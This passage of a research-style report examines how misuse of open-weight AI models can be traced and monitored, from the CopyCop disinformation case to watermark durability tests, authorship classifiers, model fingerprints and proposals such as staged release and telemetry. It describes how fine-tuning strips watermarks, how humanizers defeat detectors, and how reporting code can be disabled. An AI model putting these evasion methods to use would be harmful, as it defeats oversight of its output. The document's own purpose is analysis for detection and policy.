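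Recorded Future then named two derivatives, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, because they were the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library. Popularity is a reasonable starting point, but people have uploaded hundreds of uncensored Llama models, and Dougan may have chosen a less popular one.

Recorded Future also seems to have confused two versions of Llama. It called Llama 3.1 8B the closest match and gave that model's knowledge cutoff as March 2023. Meta gives that date for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. Both suspected derivatives have "Llama 3" in their names, so the company probably meant Llama 3 8B.

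Other accounts are less cautious. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an AI-generated summary, states as fact that the network uses Llama 3. Even Recorded Future's later blog post, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, says without qualification that the network relies on uncensored versions of a popular open-source model.

### AI, model family or individual copy

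Tracing an article can mean answering any of three questions:

- Did AI write it?
- Which model family did the AI belong to?
- Which copy of the model wrote it, and who was using that copy?

The leaked replies answer the first question for the CopyCop articles that contain them. The second question has only a probable answer. To answer the third, Recorded Future connected the sites to Dougan using their web servers, registration records and other investigators' work, and relied little on the articles' wording.

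The answers may also change over time. CopyCop was already publishing AI-written articles in March 2024, a month before Meta released Llama 3, so it must have started with a different model. At the roundtable, Dougan said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning Western models. If he did fine-tune one, the current model may exist only on his servers.

### Watermarks added during generation

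A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that the developer can detect. In one common method for text, a secret key and the preceding words determine a "green list" of tokens, which changes at every step. The program that runs the model slightly raises the chance of choosing a green token. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

Suppose the green list always contains a quarter of the vocabulary and an article has 200 tokens. Ordinary text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 200 × 0.25 × 0.75). A count of 90 would be more than six standard deviations above the average, and would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion ordinary articles.

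Google has used a watermark of this general type, SynthID, in its own products. But Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* why it doesn't work for open-weight models. The weights only produce a probability for each possible next token, and separate software chooses the token and adds the watermark. Anyone with the weights can run them with software that doesn't add the watermark. The same is true of an image generator if a separate program adds the watermark to the finished picture.

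### Watermarks trained into the weights

Developers can instead put the watermark into the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked text. One way is to train the model to imitate a copy of itself that uses a green list. Another, called GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the weights and later tests whether a text fits that noise.

Gloaguen and colleagues marked Llama 2 7B with several of these methods, changed the model as ordinary users might, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each change. They set the detector so that about 5 per cent of unmarked texts would trigger it.

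| Change to the marked model | Detected, imitation method | Detected, GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 98% | 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning with an adapter on web text | 76% | 86% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression hardly affects these watermarks, because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning damages them much more, even when the user doesn't know the watermark exists, and the damage is greatest on the kind of text used for the fine-tuning. If Dougan fine-tuned a watermarked model on TASS articles, the watermark would probably weaken most in news stories, the kind of text he publishes.

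Newer methods are more durable, but not enough to rely on. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into scores for each token. To detect marked text, it compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught nearly all texts from a marked model that had not been altered further. After another model had paraphrased the texts, it caught 91 per cent of those from Llama 2 7B and 79 per cent of those from Mistral 7B.

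They also fine-tuned the marked Llama to follow instructions, a common way to turn a base model into a chatbot. Detection remained at 100 per cent when the model continued news articles but fell to 70 per cent when it answered instructions. Dougan's leaked replies show that he instructed his model to rewrite articles, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to an operation like his.

OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the unmarked original model secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. So a developer can't add it to a model whose original weights are already public, such as Llama 3. Bakshi and colleagues note that their score has no fixed error rate, because its typical value for unmarked text depends on the text's source. A threshold that works for American news may produce more false alarms on Turkish news or on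 another model's output.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that an ordinary merge of models can remove a watermark by accident. People have uploaded more than 40,000 merged models to Hugging Face. At every training step, the researchers temporarily mix the watermarked model with an unwatermarked copy and adjust the weights so that the mixture also produces watermarked text. In one type of merge, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51.

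Fine-tuning still makes the method much less effective. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28 and 40 per cent on other subjects. Merging the fine-tuned models recovered some of the loss.

Trained-in watermarks also exist for images. *AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains one into an adapter for an image generator, so that every picture made with the adapter carries the mark. The watermark is meant to protect the adapter maker's copyright, and someone who makes an adapter for illegal images has no reason to use it.

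Few if any of the models in wide use seem to have a watermark in their weights. Casper and colleagues found no mention of a method for tracing a model in the documentation of the ten language-model families mentioned earlier, or in that of several image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes.

### Classifiers that read only the content

A passive classifier relies on features of a text such as word choice and sentence structure. It doesn't need a watermark, so it can also be used on output from models that are already public.

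Classifiers have become very good at telling whether AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly labelled one as AI-written and Pangram none.

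The best models did less well on human text that AI had rewritten or polished, two types that matter for CopyCop. They detected the AI's wording only 77 to 81 per cent of the time. Some of these texts had hardly changed, however, so CopyCop's complete rewrites should be easier to detect.

The second type is recent news. The models labelled 0.5 to 5 per cent of new articles as AI-written although Pangram classified them as human-written. Some of these may have been AI-written articles that Pangram missed. Nobody had independently established who wrote them, so the false-alarm rate on current news is unknown.

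Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 200 human texts and found no false alarms. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of human texts would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing this test (0.985 to the power of 200). The false-alarm rate also depends on which results are counted as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers included "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results.

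A writer who wants to avoid detection can use a "humanizer", a program that rewords AI text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts that had been run through a humanizer. CopyCop's operators left the chatbot's replies in some articles, so they may not bother with such a program, but a more careful group could.

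Classifiers are less accurate on the second question, especially for open-weight models. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. The two best classifiers identified the right company for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 per cent of texts from the other eight companies, which include Alibaba and Moonshot.

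A trained classifier can recognise Llama's text too. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a language model for each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. Their system, ATLAS, calculates how predictable a text is with each add-on and chooses the family that fits best.

| Text to identify | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Same subjects and model versions as in training | 99.7% |
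| New subjects | 98.0% |
| Newer model versions | 84.3% |
| New subjects and newer versions | 74.3% |

Random guessing among the five families would be right 20 per cent of the time, so even the lowest result is useful. But ATLAS has to choose one of the five, so it would wrongly attribute a text from Qwen, which is not among them. CopyCop also publishes in French, Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, while researchers have tested attribution methods mostly on English, according to *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025).

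Researchers now pay more attention to model families than to individual models. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test for AI-written code, explains that there are too many models to tell them all apart. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuned versions of a model often produce text with overlapping statistical patterns. If two people run identical copies of dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b with the same settings and prompts, their outputs will have the same patterns, so no classifier could tell the copies apart.

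Models can sometimes identify a person from their writing. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, without searching the web. This ability depends on the model having been trained on a lot of the author's writing. It might help identify someone from a post about their own work or a prompt they accidentally published, but an article that Llama rewrote from a newspaper contains little of Dougan's own style.

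### Ten million items

Even when a detector is accurate, most of its hits can be wrong if what it looks for is rare. Suppose Meta checks 10 million articles, of which 1,000 came from a particular Llama model. The detector catches half of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,000. Meta gets 500 correct hits and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 5 per cent of its hits are right.

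A better detection rate would help only a little. If the detector caught all 1,000 articles, about 9 per cent of hits would be right. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | False hits | Share of hits that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, a common setting in watermark tests | 99,990 | 0.5% |
| 0.5%, Gemini's result on new news articles | 49,995 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 4.8% |
| 0.01%, Gemini's result on the 9,687 human texts | About 1,000 | 33% |

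The two Gemini results are for telling AI writing from human writing. Identifying one model is harder, because the detector must also reject text from every other model. Suppose that 1,000 of a million AI-written articles came from Llama and the rest were spread evenly over the other four families in ATLAS's test. At 74.3 per cent accuracy, with mistakes also spread evenly, ATLAS would correctly label 743 articles as Llama's and wrongly label about 64,000 others as Llama's. About 1 in 90 of its Llama labels would be right.

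Detectors are far more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose investigators already suspect a group of websites with 2,000 articles, half of them written by the model. The same detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would correctly flag 500 articles and wrongly flag about one. Recorded Future worked in roughly this order, finding CopyCop's sites through their servers and registration details before it considered which model had written the articles.

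Investigators can also test a site's articles together. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* describes a test of whether most items in a collection came from a particular model, and applies it to computer code. A pattern too weak to prove anything about one article may be convincing across 500, provided the detector's errors don't all have the same cause. If a detector mistakes one newspaper's house style for Llama's, it will make the same mistake across 500 articles from that newspaper.

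### Fingerprints of a running service

A developer that suspects a chatbot or endpoint is running its model can look for a model fingerprint, a property of the model's answers that shows which model it is or was derived from. This requires only access to the service, while methods for identifying a model's parent from its weights need the weight file.

A developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. It can also look for natural differences between models, such as each model family's way of splitting text into tokens. Many services report how many tokens a prompt contained, so if two services return the same counts for a long list of odd prompts, they may be running related models.

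*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that such a test worked perfectly on the services used to develop it. On new services, it could give a result in only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. If the same proportions held for all related pairs, it would find about a quarter of them. Matching counts also show only that two services handle text in the same way, and unrelated models can use the same tokenizer.

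Other black-box fingerprints, including the one described earlier that matched derivatives to their families, use only a model's answers and do better in tests. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that black-box methods are generally less reliable than methods that examine the weights, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A service can also change its instructions to the model or filter its answers.

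A fingerprint would have helped little against CopyCop. Recorded Future could see the chat program's login page but had no account to send it questions. Even a successful test would have shown only which model was running that day, and could not have proved that the same model had written an article six months earlier.

### Leaked replies, files and seized computers

The most specific evidence often comes from ordinary mistakes. One CopyCop article ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Another included the model's reply that the text it was given to rewrite was unclear. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which might explain why these replies kept appearing. But models that still have their refusals sometimes produce similar replies, so the replies don't prove that the model was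 uncensored.

A search engine can find such phrases easily, but they rarely include the model's name. File metadata, the hidden information stored with a picture or document, can be more precise. Some popular programs for running image generators save the prompt, the settings and the model's name in each picture file. But anyone can edit this metadata, and many websites remove it when someone uploads a picture.

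Police who seize a computer may find the model, the prompts and the finished files on it. Together these can answer all three questions, much as malware code can contain both a model's name and the instructions given to it. But the police must already have a suspect, and they have no general duty to tell the model's developer what they found.

### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Casper and colleagues, citing its work and other research, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such material with AI. They give no figure for how common these tools are.

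The IWF's analysts examined images that offenders had shared on a dark-web forum and read what the offenders wrote there about the software they used. The IWF's conclusion about the models therefore rests mainly on what users said, as Recorded Future's did with Dougan, and not on a technical test that can identify which model made a given image.

Offenders talking among themselves have less reason to lie about their software than someone speaking on television, and the IWF could compare their statements with the images they posted. The finding is also plausible because a closed provider can refuse such requests and report the customer. But forum members may differ from people who never share their images, and a tool that is common on one forum may not be common elsewhere.

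This gives the developer of an image generator good evidence that people are misusing open-weight models in a particular way. It doesn't show how many of the images came from that developer's model, or which of the model's many derivatives the offenders used.

### Models trained on other models' output

It may not be possible to trace a text to a single model, because distilled models, which developers train on another model's output, pick up some of that model's habits. Desai and colleagues found that classifiers usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, and they suggest that distillation may be the reason.

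Ko and colleagues tested the effect directly by giving ATLAS text from models whose makers had disclosed training them on another model's output. ATLAS identified the right teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher had started from different base models. This can help a developer find out whether a rival has copied its model's output. But someone using ATLAS to trace a fake news article might blame the teacher's developer for text that a student model wrote.

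Watermarks can spread in the same way. One method that Gloaguen and colleagues tested trains a model on watermarked text until the model produces the watermark itself. A company could do this by accident if it trained on another developer's watermarked output, and that developer's detector might then flag text from a model the developer had never released.

Dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b, one of the two models CopyCop is suspected of using, is built on Meta's weights. Its makers state on its model card that they trained it on text generated by GPT-4, among other models. Comparing weights would therefore trace the model to Meta, while a classifier that judged only the style of its articles might attribute them to OpenAI.

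## Proposals for making use more visible

Most of the evidence so far comes from records companies already keep or from users' mistakes. Researchers and government agencies have proposed ways to collect more of it deliberately.

Two imaginary users, both planning to write scam messages, can serve as a test of these proposals. One is a group of skilled programmers who download a model and run it on their own processors. The other is a novice who rents a server from a cloud company, installs Ollama and downloads an uncensored derivative. Tse and colleagues would call the group a "professional team", able to retrain a model fully, and the novice an "ordinary user", who relies on tools made by others. They point out that once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, any number of ordinary users can run it.

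### Staged release

A developer can offer a model through its own service before publishing the weights, and during that time it sees as much as a closed provider does. Partnership on AI recommends starting this way with models that can act online by themselves. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also advised developers to watch how people use a model at each stage.

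Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of ten model families from 2025, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5. In August 2026, Z.AI tried a staged release with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of this skill, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At first, only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners.

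Security partners can tell Z.AI what experts can get the model to do, but not how strangers would choose to use it. Z.AI had a better chance to learn about ordinary use from a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which it offered anonymously on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha. It published the weights after the model had become popular. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the full model had 94,403, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

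Even a public trial can miss rare misuse. Suppose 50,000 people try a model in two weeks, and 1 user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. The expected number of attempts is 0.5, and the developer has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. A longer trial would help, but the paper on ChatBIT came out 16 months after Meta released the first Llama, and few developers would delay a release for that long.

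The skilled group can wait for the weights. The novice is more likely to use the trial, since a hosted model is easier to use than a rented server, but the developer may be unable to see what he does after the trial ends. Honest users who need privacy also have to wait for the weights. Partnership on AI also warns that the weights may leak during a limited release.

Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which the user's machine runs some of the model's layers during the trial and the developer's server runs the rest. The model can't produce text without the server, so the developer knows when somebody is using it, though some of these systems hide the prompts from the server. The constant exchange between the two machines slows the model down, and if the developer withholds only a small part of the model, attackers can easily reconstruct it. Once the developer releases all the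 weights, it also loses this way of knowing when the model is in use.

### Sharing logs and usage figures

Hugging Face and the hosting services already have useful records, so sharing them should take less work than collecting new ones. Partnership on AI proposes that developers, hosts and app makers publish regular reports with total usage and the number of rule violations. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), written for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that regulators should know which companies build on each model, and in which industries and countries. It compares this with how credit card companies give anonymised payment data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which makes it public.

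Hubs could publish how many accounts downloaded each model, which would exclude the repeat requests that inflate public totals. Hugging Face gave Longpre and colleagues the records for such a count, but those records end in August 2025. Publishing detailed logs could reduce Hugging Face's revenue, since it sells them to publishers on its most expensive plan.

Figures from hosts would show that a model is running and, roughly, who uses it and for what. Stein and Dunlop note that hosts hesitate to disclose such figures because of concerns about competition and privacy. Removing names may not protect customers. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents finding that timestamps and details of an activity can help outsiders identify a user. If a host reports that one customer in Iceland's fishing industry sent 40,000 requests, competitors can probably guess which company it was. The host could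 leave out every group with fewer than 50 customers, but that would also hide a gang of five.

Some software, such as PySyft from the non-profit OpenMined, lets researchers send a calculation to the host's server and get back only the result, so they never see the underlying data. But a result about a very small group can still reveal who is in it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

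Hubs could also check where each uploaded model came from. The UK AI Security Institute believes the main obstacle to wider use of model-tracing tools is integrating them into hubs. If Hugging Face tested every upload, the novice's uncensored model would appear in its parent's family tree even if its maker had left out the base_model tag. The developer would learn that the derivative existed and how often people downloaded it, but not who the novice was.

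The skilled group would appear in the hub's figures as one download, or not at all. In comments for NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, Hugging Face pointed out that people can also share weights privately or through file-sharing networks. GitHub argued in its own comments that most material on the internet stays obscure unless online platforms help people find it. This applies well to the novice, who needs a search page and instructions, but less well to the skilled group, which needs only a link.

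The novice would add one download from a cloud company's address. He wouldn't appear in any host's usage figures, because he runs the model himself.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies know who pays for their processors, and some researchers want them to check customers' identities much as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes this for customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a much stricter system in which providers would log all access and usage under each customer's identity, report suspicious activity and let regulators inspect the records.

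According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud providers already collect customer details for billing, and technical data to keep their machines working. Measurements of how heavily a job uses a processor and its memory could help them identify the kind of job. By design, they typically can't inspect or keep the most detailed information. Customers can also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down.

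These checks would therefore mainly give the provider a more reliable name for each customer. The provider would have to look inside a server to find out which model it runs, and many businesses rent servers on the understanding that the provider won't do this.

Egan and Heim's threshold would also exclude both scammers. Developers train the largest models on thousands of processors, but running a finished model takes far fewer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take about 377 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on one machine with eight H100s. The novice's small model needs only one processor.

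A threshold low enough to include the novice would also include students, start-ups and hospitals. If 100,000 customers each rent a single processor and ten of them are scammers, the provider would have to check 10,000 customers for every scammer. The novice would probably pass, because he has a real name and no criminal record. The check would be most useful later, if police traced a scam to his server and asked who had rented it. He could avoid the check by choosing a provider in a country without such rules.

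The skilled group rents nothing, so no provider can check it. Egan and Heim leave open the possibility of including hardware sellers and companies' own data centres, but only above the threshold. Regulators would need a register of much smaller purchases to find the group, which could still avoid the register by buying second-hand processors.

Even if the checks worked, the developer might learn little from them. Under the stricter system, reports of suspicious activity would go to the authorities, who would have to identify the model involved and then tell the developer.

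### Voluntary telemetry

vLLM and some other programs already send technical data to their makers. With the user's consent, they could also report the exact model, how long it ran and perhaps a sample of prompts. Stein and Dunlop mention voluntary samples of this kind as an alternative to broader monitoring, but say that few people share them so far. OpenRouter's discount for customers who let it classify their prompts suggests that some would agree in return for a reward.

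Opt-in reporting could reveal more about private use than any log kept by a hub or cloud company, but the people who agreed to it would not be typical. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's users misuse it, and 10 per cent of honest users but only 0.1 per cent of misusers turn reporting on. Misusers would then make up about 0.01 per cent of the people in the data, a hundredth of their true share. The developer could still learn which languages people use and where the model makes mistakes, but could not safely conclude that misuse was rare.

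Neither the group nor the novice has any reason to turn reporting on. If the program's makers turned it on by default, the novice might not notice, but then reporting would no longer be opt-in. The group could still delete the code that sends the reports. Casper and colleagues call safety tools outside the weights "trivial" to disable, and the reporting code is outside the weights too.

Some honest users couldn't take part either. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to monitor a system in an "air-gapped" environment, one with no outside connection. A military contractor or a bank with such a network would be missing from the data even if it wanted to help.

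### Public channels for incident reports

Developers often hear about harm from others, so Partnership on AI wants developers, hosts and app makers to set up secure channels for outsiders to report it. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers and sharing anonymised cases with collections such as the AI Incident Database. Stein and Dunlop want governments to set standards and require monitoring and reporting.

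Some proposals for incident reporting cite transport safety boards, whose investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when combined with standard corrective actions. Such actions are harder to devise for an open-weight model because its developer can't stop every copy from running, whereas an aviation authority can ground every aircraft of one type.

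The existing reporting channels are also confusing. Rao and colleagues found that each database uses its own criteria and that no central body receives reports. Some workshop participants didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Others complained that incident collections depend too much on news coverage. Journalists are more likely to cover a new kind of attack, such as the first AI-powered ransomware, than a common one, such as a phishing email.

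A victim usually doesn't know which model was involved, and a better reporting form won't change that. Even scientists leave out such details. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that 19 per cent of mentions of open-weight models in research papers gave no parameter count, and 86 per cent of mentions of closed models didn't identify the exact version. It recommends that papers give an open-weight model's exact variant, size and any quantization. If journals required this, a simple text search of papers would show a developer how scientists use its models, with almost no loss of privacy for anyone.

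Incident reports are the proposal most likely to reveal the skilled group, because the group can't hide its messages even if it hides its model. The developer might learn from the reports that a new kind of scam was spreading, but it wouldn't know that its own model was responsible unless a member of the group talked or the police seized the group's computers. The novice is more likely to leave a trail to his server, where investigators could find the model file.

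De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, also wants governments and companies to share threat intelligence on AI-driven attacks more quickly. This would help a developer only if it received the information. If Alibaba had received it, for instance, it could have learned about LameHug on the day investigators found the name of Alibaba's model in the code.

### Regular surveys and scans

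Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary widely, partly because researchers used different methods. A funded programme could repeat the same scans and hub studies every year to show which changes were real. Casper and colleagues write that private companies have little incentive to develop safeguards for open-weight models. Companies probably also have little incentive to fund research that would help their competitors as much as themselves, so public money is an obvious alternative.

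The US government came close to proposing such a programme in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, had to consider whether to restrict open weights and found too little evidence to justify doing so. NTIA's *Recommendations* instead advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and consider acting when the risks crossed them. The factors to consider included how many people, organisations and systems use a model or are affected by it. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

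But NTIA's worked example covers only what a model makes possible, so officials could complete the assessment without knowing whether anyone had ever used the model. To assess the risk that somebody builds a weapon with a model's help, they would ask how much expertise the person needs and how hard the materials are to get. If a master's degree is enough and a specialist supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the materials or that class of model.

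Later efforts had much the same focus. CAISI evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in 2026. Rao and colleagues' report, also from CAISI, deliberately excludes the adoption and spread of models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's new voluntary safety reviews apparently don't cover open-weight models. The government may learn from these efforts what open-weight models can do, but not who uses them.

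NTIA also wanted officials to measure how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed ones, which would give them some warning of new risks. Tse and colleagues propose that developers also use closed models as a guide, studying the abuse of comparable ones to infer how people might misuse downloaded models. This takes few resources and doesn't intrude on anyone's private use, but people who stay on a closed service may have different aims or fewer skills than those who leave it.

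Surveys of public applications can show a little more about what models are used for. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) studies which models on Hugging Face are used in public apps and demos. It warns that use in these apps and demos is not the same as commercial use.

Researchers could also run surveys. If 80 out of 1,000 randomly chosen companies said they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, the true share would probably be between 6 and 10 per cent. No scan or download log can provide that figure. Rao and colleagues report that organisations often can't tell which AI systems their staff use, especially on personal devices, so some managers would unknowingly give wrong answers.

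Neither the group nor the novice would admit to fraud in a survey. Scans would also miss the group if it had a working firewall. They might find the novice's server if he left it open by mistake, but the cloud company would still have to match the address to him.

### The case for private, unrecorded use

Many people choose open-weight models because nobody else can record how they use them. Tse and colleagues list privacy and offline use among the benefits of open weights. According to NTIA's report, as quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, open weights let people use models "without sharing data with third parties". Someone running a model on a laptop can ask about an illness, a debt or a plan to leave a violent partner without any company having a copy of the conversation.

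Governments could abuse the records too. Stein and Dunlop favour more monitoring, but warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They compare the extreme case to widely criticised plans to scan WhatsApp messages on users' own devices. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate researchers and users. A journalist in a country that tracks protesters has a legitimate reason to run a model offline.

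The burden would also fall mainly on people who obey the law. Suppose a hospital uses the same model as the scammers and cooperates with every proposal:

| Proposal | Records about the hospital | Records about the skilled group | Records about the novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Its prompts, if it joins the trial | None | His prompts, if he joins the trial |
| Hub logs | A download from its account | One download, or none | One download from a cloud address |
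| Cloud customer checks | Its name and the processors it rents | None | His name, or a false one |
| Voluntary telemetry | The model, running time and perhaps prompts | None | None, unless reporting is on by default |
| Incident reports | Its own mistakes, under its own name | Victims' accounts | Victims' accounts and perhaps his server's address |
| Surveys and scans | Its answers | None | Perhaps an exposed server |

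MacCarthy rejects a similar argument against banning open-weight models that fail safety reviews, which is that only law-abiding companies would obey the ban. He replies that opponents of gun control say the same about guns, yet in his view gun bans have greatly improved public safety. He argues that most people get models through hubs and cloud companies that US law can reach, so a ban would make dangerous models much less attractive to ordinary users even if some copies remained in circulation.

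His reply works better for bans than for monitoring. A ban may reduce harm even if some people ignore it, because fewer people will have the model. But detailed records about the hospital don't protect anyone from the skilled group.

Records about honest users can still help prevent accidents. Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in a popular open-weight model can spread to many applications, and that a fix works only if the people who run them choose to install it. If the developer had a contact address for the hospital and knew which version of the model it used, it could warn the hospital about a flaw without seeing any prompts.

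Stein and Dunlop mention a narrower form of monitoring that would suit this purpose, limited to businesses that use autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. It would probably cover the hospital but not a private person with a laptop. It would not reach the skilled group, which has no registered business for a regulator to inspect.

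## What a promise to monitor can mean

Developers often promise regulators, customers or the public that they will monitor a model after release. An open-weight developer can make this promise in the same words as a closed provider, even though it has no logs of private use. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is useful for checking what such a promise can cover, because it lists monitoring methods individually.

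### The EU's eleven methods

The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET. Companies may also comply in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

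Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter of the Code that contains the monitoring rules. These rules apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that the rules would affect only 5 to 15 companies.

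Many models people misuse are far too small to reach the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight for each token of training data. A model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 7.2 × 10^23 calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. A promise made under the Code would therefore probably not cover small models like the Llama derivatives that CopyCop is suspected of using.

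For the models it covers, the Code's Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate post-market monitoring". The developer must gather information that could show whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not adopt.

| Suggested method | Possible without access to prompts? | What an open-weight developer could learn |
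|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | Yes | Problems of people who choose to write in |
| Reporting channels, possibly anonymous | Yes | What witnesses and whistleblowers know |
| Incident reporting forms | Yes | Harm that somebody has connected with the model |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Yes | The model's weaknesses |
| Community tests and public leaderboards | Yes | What the model can do |
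| Frequent talks with people the model affects | Yes | Harm those people have noticed |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Yes | Public use, and private use that leaves traces there |
| Supporting outside research | Yes | Mostly what the model can do, sometimes how people use it |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | No, except for watermarks or metadata in published output | Use of its own service, and of other services that share data |
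| Collecting information about breaches of the rules of use | Partly | Breaches that are public or that somebody reports |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning | No | Hidden reasoning on its own service, if it hides any |

An open-weight developer can carry out eight of the eleven methods in full without seeing a prompt. A developer with no service of its own could probably satisfy the measure with these eight alone. But three of them (rewards for finding flaws, community tests and outside research) mainly show what a model can do rather than how people use it.

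Measure 3.5 has no separate standard for open-weight models, though it mentions downloadable weights twice. Its example of hidden reasoning (the steps some models write out before they answer) covers only models whose weights the public cannot download. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning directly.

The other mention concerns outside evaluators. Signatories have to give an adequate number of them free access to the model, and publishing the weights is one permitted way to do this. An open-weight developer therefore meets part of the requirement by releasing the model, but it may still have to provide the version with the fewest safeguards if it has not published that one. Evaluators who download the weights have no duty to tell the developer what they find.

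A company that offers its own products based on the model must monitor the model in those products too. If DeepSeek signed the Code, it would have to monitor the model in its chat service. The rule is sensible, since DeepSeek has logs to examine. But a developer that only uploads weights would have no such service to monitor, so a developer could reduce its monitoring work by leaving all hosting to others.

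It is less clear when the monitoring may stop. The Code defines it as lasting until "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market", but the definition doesn't mention copies that other people distribute, which may keep running for years. A developer could argue that deleting its own hub page retires the model, and a regulator could reply that the model is still available from everyone who re-uploaded it.

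### Effort and result

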